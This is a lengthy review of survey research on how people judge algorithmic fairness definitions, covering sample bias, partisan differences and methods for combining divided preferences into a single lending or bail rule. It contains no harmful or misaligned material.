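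This experiment is better evidence than the first that people limit how much accuracy they will give up for equality, because equal impact clearly helped qualified women and support still fell. But it also matters whom the extra mistakes harm. If equal numbers of men and women were qualified, both algorithms in the 20-point version wrongly refused 15% of qualified applicants overall, so the lost accuracy must have come from extra loans to people who would default. Participants had also read that accuracy was closely tied to the bank's financial performance. They were mostly deciding how many bad loans a bank should make for the sake of equality, and might accept fewer extra mistakes if those mistakes were missed cancers.

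### Democrats and Republicans

The partisan difference was large in both experiments.

| Predicted chance of choosing equal impact | Main experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 66% |
| Independents | 54% | 41% |
| Republicans | 33% | 34% |

In the main experiment, Democrats preferred equal impact at nearly every value of every attribute, but not when it reduced accuracy by 20%. Republicans preferred equal treatment at every value except a 5% loss of accuracy, where they were evenly divided. Because Republicans preferred equal treatment even at the largest disadvantage, the results don't support the claim in Mourali and colleagues' discussion that conservatives preferred equal impact when the inequality was large enough. Republicans may have favoured equal impact when a large disadvantage came with a small loss of accuracy, but the published averages don't show whether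 they did.

Bansak and Paulson, by contrast, found no fundamental conflict between the parties, but the two studies are more compatible than they look. In the other study, lost accuracy reduced support for equal impact by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, although the size of the disadvantage mattered less to Republicans. The parties differed most in how willing they were to choose equal impact in the first place. Bansak and Paulson couldn't have observed this difference, because their respondents chose between two sets of numbers, neither of which represented a principle. The names "equal treatment" and "equal impact" may also have reminded people of political arguments they already had opinions about.

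### Parity at a price

Bansak and Paulson tested equal false positive rates, and Mourali and colleagues tested equal shares of mistakes and then equal rates of wrongful refusal. Neither study tested demographic parity, so neither refutes Srivastava and colleagues' finding that it matched most people's choices. But both undermine the inference from "people prefer parity" to "people want a lender to adopt parity". In Mourali and colleagues' experiments, support for the same definition could fall from a majority to a minority when the loss of accuracy rose by ten or fifteen points.

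However, people don't always withdraw their support for a fairness policy when told what it would sacrifice. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) describes a poll about giving defendants free rides to court so that they don't go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents lived further away on average, so their rides cost more, and giving them more rides meant keeping fewer people out of jail in total. The vast majority of respondents still wanted to give up some efficiency. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), which may describe the same poll, reports that only 19% of 144 respondents chose the policy that minimised jailing. The most popular policy matched the racial make-up of the population, which is close to demographic parity.

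The result may differ because living far from the courthouse doesn't make anyone less deserving of a ride, whereas people may feel that someone who will default has a weaker claim to a loan. Respondents also saw a graphic of the options, so they didn't have to work out the racial balance from other numbers.

Some respondents may not separate fairness from accuracy. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about hiring, mortgages, prison sentences and medical insurance. One hiring question offered four systems, from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that didn't favour them but was highly incorrect. Preferences depended heavily on the setting, and participants regarded unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy. That is sensible, because a system that strongly favours brunettes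 is wrong about their chances. Someone who picks the "accurate" option may therefore think she is rejecting bias. Telling respondents how many people in each group suffer each kind of mistake, as the loan follow-up partly did, would make the choice clearer.

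## Choosing the respondents and the setting

Most of the percentages so far come from Americans who do small online tasks for money on Mechanical Turk or Prolific. How well these results reflect public opinion depends on how closely the participants resemble the public. For some decisions, the public may not be the right group to ask.

### How online samples differ from the population

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) compares its 329 Prolific respondents with US census figures and 2016 Pew Research Center data on politics. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) describes its 747 Mechanical Turk workers. The table adds the political leanings that Srivastava and colleagues reported. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

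| | United States | Srivastava and colleagues | Hannan and colleagues | Grgić-Hlača and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal or Democrat | 33% | 74% | 58% | 51% |
| Conservative or Republican | 29% | 19% | 31% | 25% |
| White | 61% | – | 76% | 74% |
| Black | 12% | – | 11% | 6% |
| Hispanic | 18% | – | 7% | 8% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 30% | – | – | 61% |

The political comparison is rough because another 34% of the country is moderate or independent. Many of those people lean towards a party, and Hannan and colleagues counted them with that party. Even so, liberals outnumber conservatives by at least 26 points in all three samples, compared with four points nationally. This is despite Grgić-Hlača and colleagues running extra rounds to recruit right-leaning people.

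Their sample also skews younger than their census comparison suggests. They report that 54% of respondents were under 35, compared with 46% in the census, but the census figure seems to include children. Without the roughly 22% of Americans who are under 18, the census figure would be about 31%.

A lopsided sample distorts an average only if the over-represented people answer differently from the rest. In Srivastava and colleagues' crime scenario, liberals' and conservatives' answers matched demographic parity at similar rates, so a different mix of the two would barely change the overall rate. But the sample included so few conservatives that the true share of conservatives whose answers match demographic parity could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly 90%.

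Conclusions about accuracy depend more on who is surveyed, because Democrats and Republicans disagree about how much accuracy to give up. If each party's support matched the figures in Mourali and colleagues' loan follow-up, 58% of a sample with Srivastava and colleagues' political mix would support the "equal impact" algorithm, compared with about 47% of a sample with the national mix. Estimates of how well people understand the definitions also depend on who is surveyed, since graduates scored higher on Saha and colleagues' test.

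Researchers can give more weight to answers from under-represented groups, but only if the sample includes enough people from those groups. About 19 of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' respondents were Black, and the analysis compared white respondents with everyone else. Weighting also can't correct for unmeasured differences. Both platforms let researchers screen workers by their past approval or completion rates, so these respondents are used to their access to work depending on a score. That could make them view algorithms more or less favorably.

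### Politics and personal experience

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant in a bail decision. The facts ranged from earlier offences to race. These ratings concern a model's inputs, not the fairness definitions that compare its results across groups, but they are among the better evidence about which respondents disagree with each other.

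Political leaning mattered most. Each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-point scale raised the average rating by about a quarter of a point, so the two ends differed by about one point. For juvenile offences, they differed by about one and a half points. But liberals and conservatives put the eight facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge near the top and race near the bottom.

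The 48 or so respondents who had attended a bail hearing thought it less fair than others did to use juvenile records, by 0.8 points for felonies and 0.7 for misdemeanours. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that oversight boards should consider personal experience as well as demographics when choosing members, but the evidence for this is thin. Apart from politics, they made 72 comparisons, testing nine characteristics against eight facts. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce three or four significant results, and they found three. The result for juvenile felonies is stronger than a typical chance result, but the effect of attending a hearing was not significant when averaged over all eight facts.

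It would also help to know why people had attended bail hearings, since defendants, victims and lawyers probably have different opinions of juvenile records.

### Gender, and an hour of discussion

Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, surveyed 163 people through social media and email lists, 573 through Google Consumer Surveys and 87 students in two computer science classes. One question was whether a program should use gender to recommend courses if this made its recommendations more accurate but steered women away from science. Another described a program that was much more likely to rate Black defendants as high risk, even among people who would not reoffend. Respondents said whether such disparities should be removed if that made the program less accurate.

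The table gives average answers from 1 to 7, with men's first and women's second. Higher numbers mean more support.

| | Social media | Google | Students before class | Students after class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use gender to recommend courses | 2.9, 1.7 | 3.0, 2.5 | 2.1, 1.4 | 2.5, 1.6 |
| Remove racial disparities at the expense of accuracy | 3.9, 5.0 | not asked | 4.4, 5.3 | 4.4, 5.0 |
| Use algorithms instead of judges | 4.2, 3.7 | not asked | 3.6, 2.8 | 4.6, 3.9 |

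The gender gap was significant for course recommendations in every survey, and for racial disparities in every survey except the last. On average, men and women both opposed using gender to recommend courses and differed only in how strongly. Srivastava and colleagues' survey found no significant gender difference, but it could not have detected a disagreement about how much accuracy to sacrifice.

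Between the two student surveys, Pierson gave an hour-long lecture on algorithmic fairness, with time for questions and discussion. Afterwards, 92% of students said at least one of their opinions had changed, though for most the change was slight. They became more favourable to using algorithms in criminal justice and to using gender in course recommendations. They were only a little less convinced that COMPAS was unfair, although much of the lecture had covered competing definitions of fairness.

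After discussion, the students' answers about course recommendations became more spread out, and the gender gaps did not consistently shrink. Pierson suggests that opinions about what fairness means may be harder to change than opinions about whether algorithms predict well.

The study had no comparison class, and it can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the lecture. Students had heard that judges have the same problems as algorithms and make noisier predictions, so it isn't surprising that they liked algorithms more. A survey designer who wants informed opinions could give different groups lectures with different emphases, then check whether the groups reach the same opinions.

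### The same people, a different service

Hannan and colleagues tested how much answers depend on what is at stake. Each respondent made ten choices, each between two imaginary people who differed at random in age, race, criminal history, health, occupation, children, upbringing and political party. The person chosen would receive one of four services: housing for homeless people, tuition assistance at a community college, life-saving treatment for COVID-19, or a device to relieve mild discomfort from it.

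Respondents favoured older people for housing and pain relief, but younger people for tuition assistance and life-saving treatment. They chose a 70-year-old for tuition assistance only about 40% of the time, where indifference would give 50%. Other preferences were the same for all four services. Respondents favoured people with children over people without, and disfavoured people with a history of violent crime.

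This has consequences for fairness definitions, although it wasn't a test of them. Someone who thinks a young patient should get the ventilator does not want demographic parity between age groups in that setting, whatever she thinks about parity between races in lending. A hospital therefore can't use a survey about loans to learn which definition its patients would prefer, and an answer about race may not apply to age.

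The respondents also largely ignored race when it appeared in a profile, but consistently penalised criminal records. Hannan and colleagues point out that a model built on these preferences would indirectly disadvantage Black people because of racial inequality in the criminal justice system. So people can reject race as a reason for a decision and still choose a rule that violates demographic parity by race.

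Hannan and colleagues analysed only one characteristic of their respondents, political affiliation. Democrats favoured fellow Democrats by almost ten percentage points, and Republicans favoured fellow Republicans by about five. Democrats also preferred people who had grown up poor to people who had grown up rich, while Republicans showed no significant preference.

Wording mattered less. Some respondents chose the "most fair" outcome, while others chose who should get the service. Separately, some chose one person to receive a service, while others chose one person to lose it. Both wording differences were tested for each of four services. Three of the eight tests were significant, all for tuition or pain relief, and only one, giving versus taking away tuition assistance, would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. This is mildly reassuring for surveys that treat "fair"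 and "should" as the same, but the tests didn't cover loaded terms such as "discriminatory" or "mistakenly denied bail".

Other evidence suggests that the setting matters less than these results imply. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe a study by Albach and Wright, who asked people which facts an algorithm may fairly use in six kinds of decision, including bail, loans and hospital resources. Judgements were mostly consistent across the six. Perhaps people have fairly stable views about which facts are legitimate, but weigh those facts differently when deciding who gets a ventilator.

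### Potential borrowers choose their own definitions

*I think this is fair* reports a study of 30 people in Glasgow who had no training in AI, each of whom took part for nearly two hours. They stood in for anyone a credit-rating model might assess, and 14 had applied for a loan. They explored a model trained on German credit records, picked the features on which it should not discriminate, and chose a definition of fairness for each feature, with the option of making up their own. The analysis covers 26 participants and 128 choices.

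| Definition | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness: the result stays the same if only this feature changes | 31 |
| A custom definition | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity: equal approval rates among people who match on a relevant factor, such as the size of the loan | 18 |
| Consistency: similar people get the same result | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
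| Equal false positive rates, or predictive parity | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Twenty participants used different definitions for different features. One chose equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for gender. Most custom definitions combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness. Participants also cared about more groups than surveys usually include. "Foreign worker" and gender tied as the most popular features to protect, with 21 people each, and 15 people chose whether someone had registered a telephone number.

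None of the 26 participants chose demographic parity, which had matched the responses of most participants in Srivastava and colleagues' study. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if even a quarter of people like these favoured demographic parity, the probability that none of 26 would choose it is less than one in a thousand. But the two studies differ in setting, country, list of options and amount of explanation, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. Conditional statistical parity may have attracted people who would otherwise have picked demographic parity, the simpler version.

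The method probably also favoured individual definitions. Someone who has just said that a telephone number is irrelevant to credit would naturally check whether changing the number changes the result, which is the test for counterfactual fairness. Participants also read descriptions of each definition's strengths and limitations, which could have put them off demographic parity.

The counts also leave out people who rejected the task's approach. The researchers excluded four participants who thought fairness meant judging everyone by their ability to repay, along with some answers from three who wanted certain features kept out of the model. These are reasonable opinions about fairness, and a lender would want to know how common they are. Of the 30 recruits, 29 had a degree, so they resemble the general public even less than Prolific respondents do.

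### Parents and social workers

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng et al., 2021) interviewed 12 people about a model that predicts child maltreatment. Four were parents and eight were social work students, five of whom had social work experience. A false positive from such a model can lead to an investigation of a harmless family, while a false negative can leave a child in danger.

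Support was 66.7% for equalised odds, 43.3% for demographic parity and 41.7% for "unawareness", which means keeping features such as race out of the model. Since 43.3% can't be a share of 12 participants, the percentages are probably shares of separate answers about several features. They add up to more than 100%, so participants could support definitions that conflict.

We can learn little from these percentages about parents or social workers in general. Even if eight of 12 people had supported equalised odds, the true share in a larger group could be from about 39% to 86%, and four parents are too few to compare with eight students. Such interviews are useful for the reasons people give and the options they ask for. A small study can also disprove a sweeping claim. Some of the Glasgow participants wanted several definitions at once, so a survey that allows only one will misrepresent people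 like them. It is less clear how common this is. *I think this is fair* reports that Cheng and colleagues' participants kept the same preference across protected features, although they could choose from only three group definitions.

People with a stake may also object to the model itself. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* that earlier work had mostly explored concerns about how agencies use these models. They asked affected people whether agencies should use them at all. A survey that only asks families to choose between fairness definitions assumes that agencies should.

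### Other countries

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that most research on perceptions of algorithmic fairness has used American respondents, with a few exceptions in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands. In a Dutch survey, Araujo and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms to humans for high-stakes decisions in health and justice, whereas the Americans in Harrison and colleagues' bail experiments tended to prefer a human judge. The difference could reflect nationality, but it may have little to do with it, because Harrison and colleagues had first shown their participants a model's racial disparities.

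Researchers who take a survey to another country may need to change the groups it compares as well as translate it. Kandul and colleagues asked participants in Zurich to judge how an agency treated white and Black job seekers, a comparison with a particular history in the United States. Swiss respondents might have stronger feelings about nationality, as the Glasgow participants did about foreign workers.

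*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) starts from local experience instead. It presents a bilingual survey for university students in Bangladesh about ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. The survey examines how the type of error and the user's identity affect judgements of fairness, but its research questions don't include which mathematical definition people prefer, so it can't show whether Bangladeshis would agree with Americans about demographic parity. University students are also a narrow sample of Bangladeshis, as online workers are of Americans.

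### Matching the respondents to the decision

When a court or public agency acts in everyone's name, there is a strong case for surveying a national sample. The sample needs quotas for politics and education as well as age, gender and race, because all of these affect the answers. A proportional sample also includes too few people from a minority to estimate their views precisely. Among 1,000 representative Americans, about 120 would be Black, which gives a margin of error of plus or minus nine points for that group. Recruiting 400 Black respondents would reduce it to about five, and the researchers could then give those respondents' answers less weight when calculating the national figure.

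When the burden falls on a small group, as in child welfare, most members of a national sample will never face the decision. Affected people should then have a larger say, but they don't all have the same interests. Bail affects defendants and victims, and a loan model affects both the people it wrongly refuses and those who borrow more than they can repay. It makes sense to sample and report on each group separately.

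People also judge an algorithm more harshly when it decides against them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers rated an algorithm that awarded a special qualification on the site. Workers who learned that it had turned them down thought it less fair. The Glasgow researchers avoided this problem by not giving participants a credit rating of their own. Researchers surveying real applicants could question them before they receive a decision.

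Experts are most useful for questions of fact, such as how many refused applicants would have repaid, how a missed cancer harms a patient, and which definitions can be satisfied at the same time. Their preferences are a poor substitute for other people's. *I think this is fair* describes demographic parity as one of the measures AI experts use most, but its participants never chose that measure. Pierson warns that computer scientists are demographically unrepresentative, which matters if men and women disagree about fairness.

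A lender could use all of these groups at different stages. Its analysts would supply the base rates and the cost of each mistake. It would interview refused applicants and borrowers who had defaulted to learn which groups and fairness definitions the survey should cover, and whether people object to using a model at all. It could then ask a few hundred refused applicants, a few hundred borrowers who had defaulted and a national sample the same questions about the same loan decision.

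## Turning divided answers into one rule

Suppose the lender asks all of these people which fairness definition it should use, and no definition wins by a wide margin. The lender can apply only one rule to its loans, so some respondents will be disappointed. Some would be disappointed even if everybody else agreed with them, because each wants a combination of definitions that no single rule can satisfy.

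### Conflicts within and between respondents

If 70% of respondents endorse demographic parity and 60% endorse equalised odds, between 30% and 60% endorse both. The minimum is 30% because only the 30% who don't endorse demographic parity could endorse equalised odds alone. Cheng and colleagues found 66.7% support for equalised odds and 43.3% for demographic parity, so at least 10% of the answers endorsed both, assuming that the two percentages refer to the same set of answers.

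When base rates differ, no useful model can satisfy both of the definitions these respondents endorsed. Nobody had asked them to choose, so endorsing both doesn't mean they were confused. The lender could go back to them, show them the gaps that each possible rule would leave, and ask which gap they mind more.

Other respondents each have a clear order of preference but disagree with one another. Putting the choice to a vote doesn't always produce a winner.

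### Majorities that go round in a circle

Here are invented rankings from 100 respondents.

| Respondents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
| 33 | Equalised odds | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| 32 | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |

Respondents prefer demographic parity to equalised odds by 67 to 33, equalised odds to predictive parity by 68 to 32, and predictive parity to demographic parity by 65 to 35. Whichever definition the lender adopts, about two thirds of respondents would prefer the same alternative, even though each respondent's own ranking is consistent. Economists call this a Condorcet cycle.

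A cycle lets whoever organises the vote choose the result. Suppose the lender holds a vote between two definitions, then a second vote between the winner and the third. The third always wins, so the lender can get any of the three by leaving it out of the first vote.

To test for a cycle, researchers would need each respondent's ranking of at least three conflicting definitions, or a reliable vote on every pair. The main surveys don't report such rankings. Harrison and colleagues came closest, because their bail survey covered every pair of four properties, but each respondent saw only one pair, and most pairs had no clear winner. When white defendants were the disadvantaged group, respondents preferred equal false positive rates to both equal accuracy and equal outcomes, which is at least evidence against a cycle among those three.

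Saxena and colleagues collected ratings that would give a ranking for each participant, but they report only averages, and the options participants rated weren't group definitions of fairness. Bansak and Paulson asked people to rank three goals, only one of which was a fairness definition.

### Picking the most popular definition

The simplest method is to adopt the definition with the most first choices. In the invented rankings, that is demographic parity, with 35 of 100. The lender would have to ignore the 65 people who prefer predictive parity to it, including 33 who rank demographic parity last.

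The result also depends on how the survey divides the options. Suppose 40% of respondents favour demographic parity and 60% want equal error rates of some kind. If the survey lists one definition based on error rates, that definition wins. If it lists equal opportunity and equalised odds separately and each gets 30%, demographic parity wins, even though respondents' preferences are the same.

Counting only first choices also treats a mild preference the same as a strong one. Harrison and colleagues found firm supporters on both sides of the trade-offs they tested. They warn that crowdsourcing is unlikely to produce consensus and that deciding by a bare majority, "on the basis of 50% + ϵ", will probably leave many people unhappy.

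### Weighing the gaps

As a compromise, the lender could measure how far each possible rule departs from each definition, multiply each gap by a weight for that definition's importance, and choose the rule with the lowest total. The table below does this for the three lending rules compared earlier. For equalised odds, it uses the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
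|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap, in points | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Equalised odds gap | 0 | 15 | 48 |
| Predictive parity gap | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | 13.2 | 18.0 | 19.2 |
| Total with weights of 50%, 20% and 30% | 18.0 | 18.0 | 9.6 |

The first set of weights selects Rule 1, and the second selects Rule 3. For example, Rule 1's total under the first set is 0.4 × 18 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2.

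Respondents who agreed on the weights could still get either Rule 1 or Rule 3, depending on a technical choice that nobody asked them about. If the lender averaged the two equalised odds gaps instead of taking the larger, Rule 3's gap would fall from 48 points to 25.5. Its total under the first set of weights would then be 10.2, and it would beat Rule 1. Rule 3 would also win if the lender divided each gap by the largest gap in its row to put all three definitions on the same scale.

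The weights are also hard to obtain. A weight is supposed to measure how much of one gap people would accept to reduce another, which can't be read from the share of respondents who put a definition first. If 40% choose demographic parity, for example, it doesn't follow that its weight should be 40%. Conjoint experiments are better suited to measuring these trade-offs, provided that they show respondents the gaps.

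A weighted total also lets a good result on one definition make up for a very bad result on another. Rule 3 wins with the second set of weights even though it approves 80% of the repayers in group B and only 32% of those in group A. Because the total counts only gaps between groups, it doesn't penalize a rule for treating everyone badly, so it needs at least one more term that counts mistakes.

### Setting a minimum standard

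The lender could instead set the largest gap it will accept for each definition, so that a small gap on one can't offset a large gap on another. No rule meets a limit of 20 points on all three definitions, and only Rules 1 and 2 meet a limit of 30. The lender could then choose Rule 2, the more accurate of the two, which gets 86% of decisions correct compared with 80% for Rule 1.

This protects people from the worst result on any one definition, but it treats a gap of 29 points as acceptable and one of 31 as unacceptable. The lender also gets no credit for reducing a gap already within the limit. If the limits are too strict, no useful model will meet them, and the lender has to decide whose limit to relax. That could easily happen with limits taken from the public, such as the strict ones participants set in *I think this is fair*.

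For a single gap, the median answer is a reasonable choice. If everybody has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, no other limit can beat the median in a vote between the two. Cycles can return once people vote on limits for several gaps together.

A lender can limit the gaps between groups and still treat both groups equally badly, so it should also set a minimum for the rates themselves. For instance, it could promise that at least 60% of the people in each group who would repay will get a loan. Rule 3 would not meet that minimum in group A.

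### Talking it through

Voting and weighting both treat people's answers as fixed. In deliberation, people can change their answers or discover that they disagree about a fact. Someone who wants demographic parity because she thinks the lender's records underestimate group B might accept equal opportunity if the lender corrected the records.

Yaghini and colleagues want affected people, community members, experts in the field, ethicists, policymakers and system designers to decide together how much weight to give each side's input. Harrison and colleagues suggest that data scientists make their design decisions visible and let experts and the public deliberate about whether to use the model at all. They add that asking people only to choose between models is unlikely to reveal their true preferences.

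Deliberation takes time, so only a few people can take part, and confident speakers may have more influence than their arguments deserve. It may also fail to produce agreement, as it did on course recommendations in Pierson's class. A group that still disagrees needs a voting rule, and it should choose one before anyone knows which side it would favour.

### Letting people fill in the formula

All of these methods require an existing list of definitions. Yaghini and colleagues replaced the list with a general formula, taken from economic models of equal opportunity, and let respondents fill in its parts. The formula divides what is known about a person into "circumstance", which shouldn't affect how well they do, and "desert", which can justify a better or worse result. The benefit or harm a person gets from a decision is their "utility". A rule is fair if people with the same desert have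 the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances. If race is the circumstance, the true outcome is the desert and the prediction is the utility, the formula becomes equalised odds.

Yaghini and colleagues asked 90 Mechanical Turk workers 55 questions each about defendants based on the COMPAS data. In five questions, participants said whether it was acceptable for a particular feature to affect the decision. In another 25, they said which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and in the last 25, which of two would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. The researchers used the answers to estimate the weight each participant gave each feature, then averaged the weights across participants.

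| Feature of the defendant | Average effect on deserving leniency |
|---|---|
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 |
| Previous convictions | −0.25 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 |
| Not white | +0.11 |

The last two weights are positive, so participants on average thought that young and non-white defendants deserved more leniency. Yet most participants had said that race shouldn't affect decisions, and most had said the same of gender. These answers may still be consistent, since some participants thought that courts were already biased against minorities and may have wanted to compensate. The formula also uses a majority vote to decide which features count as circumstances, but its weights are averages, which a minority with strong views can shift.

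The averages also hide disagreement. The weight on being non-white was 0.16 among liberals and 0.01 among conservatives, so the overall average of 0.11 describes neither group well. The average is closer to the liberals' figure partly because 65% of participants were liberal and only 24% were conservative.

Yaghini and colleagues also combined the answers a second way, treating each person's weights as a variation on a view that society shares. Most of the resulting weights were similar to the averages, but previous convictions counted for much more. The method of combining opinions therefore affected the fairness definition, just as it affected the lender's choice of rule.

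A model trained to follow the new definition equalised utility across groups better than existing methods did. This is weak evidence for the definition, because the researchers measured utility and desert with the same participants' weights. They present the study as a proof of concept. A stronger test would be to show participants the decisions that follow from the combined definition and ask whether they accept them.

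### Demands about pairs of people

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) also dispense with a general formula. They believe people often can't explain their idea of fairness but can recognise fair and unfair treatment in a specific case, so they don't want stakeholders simply to vote on whether an existing definition such as equalised odds is best.

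In this method, a respondent sees two people and chooses one of four answers: the model must treat the two alike, must treat the first at least as well as the second, must treat the second at least as well as the first, or may treat them differently without restriction. An algorithm then searches for the most accurate model that meets these demands. Some model always meets them, because giving everybody the same prediction satisfies every demand, but such a model is useless.

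To avoid that, Jung and colleagues allow two kinds of slack. The first, γ, is the largest difference between two people's chances that doesn't count as a violation. The second, η, limits the average size of the violations beyond γ, after multiplying each by the share of respondents who made the demand.

Suppose γ is 10 percentage points and respondents have considered two demands. Sixty per cent say that a nurse should have at least as good a chance of a loan as a driver, but the model gives the driver an 80% chance and the nurse 50%. The difference exceeds γ by 20 points, which is weighted by the share of respondents who made the demand, giving 0.6 × 20 = 12. Twenty per cent make a similar demand about another pair, whose chances differ by 50 points. This violation is twice as large, but it counts for less because fewer people object to it: 0.2 × 40 = 8. The average is 10 points, so the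 model is acceptable if η is at least 10 points.

Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, without their true outcomes, and said which pairs the model should treat equally. The students asked for equal treatment 1,432 times, an average of about 33 each.

Meeting students' demands raised the model's error rate only slightly in some cases and greatly in others. With no demands to meet, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. For the most demanding students, the researchers could reduce violations no more efficiently than by mixing that model's predictions with random guesses. The number of demands explained only part of this variation. Among students who each made about 16 demands, the resulting models' error rates still differed by nearly eight percentage points.

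The students' combined demands were as hard to satisfy as those of the most demanding individuals. Jung and colleagues point out that roughly a quarter of the demands caused all the difficulty, since the model could reach its lowest error rate if the average violation was allowed to be about 25%. A model designed only for accuracy therefore already met about three quarters of the demands, and the difficult quarter consists of the cases where the students wanted something different. If a court dropped those demands to reach agreement, it would end up with the same model it would have used without consulting anyone.

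The undergraduates had no stake in COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues say the results shouldn't guide changes to it. They offer the study as a template for research with people such as prison inmates.

### Voting on each decision

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had people vote on individual decisions instead of a fairness definition. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to the neediest would be more equitable, but volunteers might have to drive further because donors are often in wealthier areas.

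Over a year, 23 participants from four groups (staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations) helped design an algorithm for matching donations to recipients. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. Participants compared pairs of recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and when they had last received food. Machine learning was used to build a model of each person's priorities from these comparisons. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then choose whichever of the two represented them better.

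When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place earns one and a third place earns none. The dispatcher sees each recipient's score and its average ranking in each stakeholder group.

The Borda rule would also produce a winner from the 100 invented rankings above, despite the cycle. Demographic parity gets 2 × 35 + 32 = 102 points, equalised odds 101 and predictive parity 97. But if one of the 35 people in the first row swapped their top two choices, equalised odds would win. The winner can also depend on whether the survey includes a losing option. Without equalised odds, predictive parity would beat demographic parity by 65 to 35.

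When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm. This result is more practical than those of the survey experiments, because participants had experience of the service and built something it could use.

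But the people who eat the food didn't take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know little about how donations reach them and that 412 Food Rescue didn't have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers.

A lender could copy the method by using stakeholders' models to rank loan applicants, without anyone having to choose between demographic parity and equalised odds. The lender would not know in advance how large the gaps between groups would be, so it would still have to measure them and decide whether they were acceptable.

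### Who has the authority to decide?

Jung and colleagues argue that researchers alone are unlikely to be the best people to define what is fair. They cite philosophers who think the best judges are the people a decision affects and experts who know its context. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) argues that involving people in the design of government systems is crucial, because public agencies pay for these systems with public resources and are supposed to serve the public's interest.

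Lee and colleagues add that participation can make an institution more legitimate and bring in knowledge that designers lack. They give the example of software for scheduling school start times in Boston. Its developers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected, and the city dropped the plan after those people objected. The example is good evidence that a system can fail if its designers don't consult people, but weaker evidence that the objectors were right about fairness, since the people who protest most effectively aren't always those with the most to lose.

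Cooper objected to Srivastava and colleagues' survey on the grounds that a popular definition can still be unfair, and several researchers who run such surveys accept this objection. Saxena and colleagues call their work descriptive and say they neither assume nor demonstrate that people's views are desirable. They write that the choice of a definition shouldn't rest solely on opinion polls, and note that people's moral judgements are often inconsistent. In one study they cite, people approved of self-driving cars that follow utilitarian principles but didn't want to buy one. Yaghini and colleagues also don't regard the average opinion of ordinary people as a sound way to settle moral dilemmas.

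Majorities may also neglect minorities. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 Americans, 120 of them Black, suppose 90% of the Black respondents and 40% of the others support equalising false positive rates in bail decisions. The proposal would lose with 460 supporters (108 + 352), even though Black defendants are the group that COMPAS most often wrongly labelled high-risk. Giving the two groups of respondents equal total weight would raise support to 65%.

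Yaghini and colleagues think it may be appropriate to give extra weight to the answers of people who have more at stake or whom earlier decisions excluded. They also say that a simple majority shouldn't determine a minority's rights. But somebody has to choose the weights, and using a survey to choose them would first require deciding whose answers should count.

The law limits the options too. Harrison and colleagues trace demographic parity to disparate impact in American employment law, under which a large enough difference between groups in favourable decisions is evidence of discrimination that an employer can rebut. An employer with a large gap may therefore have to justify it even if the public prefers another definition. Closing the gap by using different cutoffs for different groups may also be illegal. Yaghini and colleagues say there must be ways to overrule opinions that violate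 legal requirements or basic rights. Their own participants' average weights might need overruling, because those weights made a defendant's race part of what he deserved.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much the law and basic rights leave for the public to decide. Those who want more participation don't generally claim that a poll can override people's rights, and few who distrust polls argue that engineers should choose a definition by themselves. In the loan example, if a court would treat Rule 3's extra refusals in group A as discrimination, the lender can't adopt that rule however many respondents want it. The choice between Rules 1 and 2 then depends largely on how well the lender's model predicts, which is a question for its analysts. The public would have more to decide if the lender could also change its loan terms, its records or the amount it was willing to lose.
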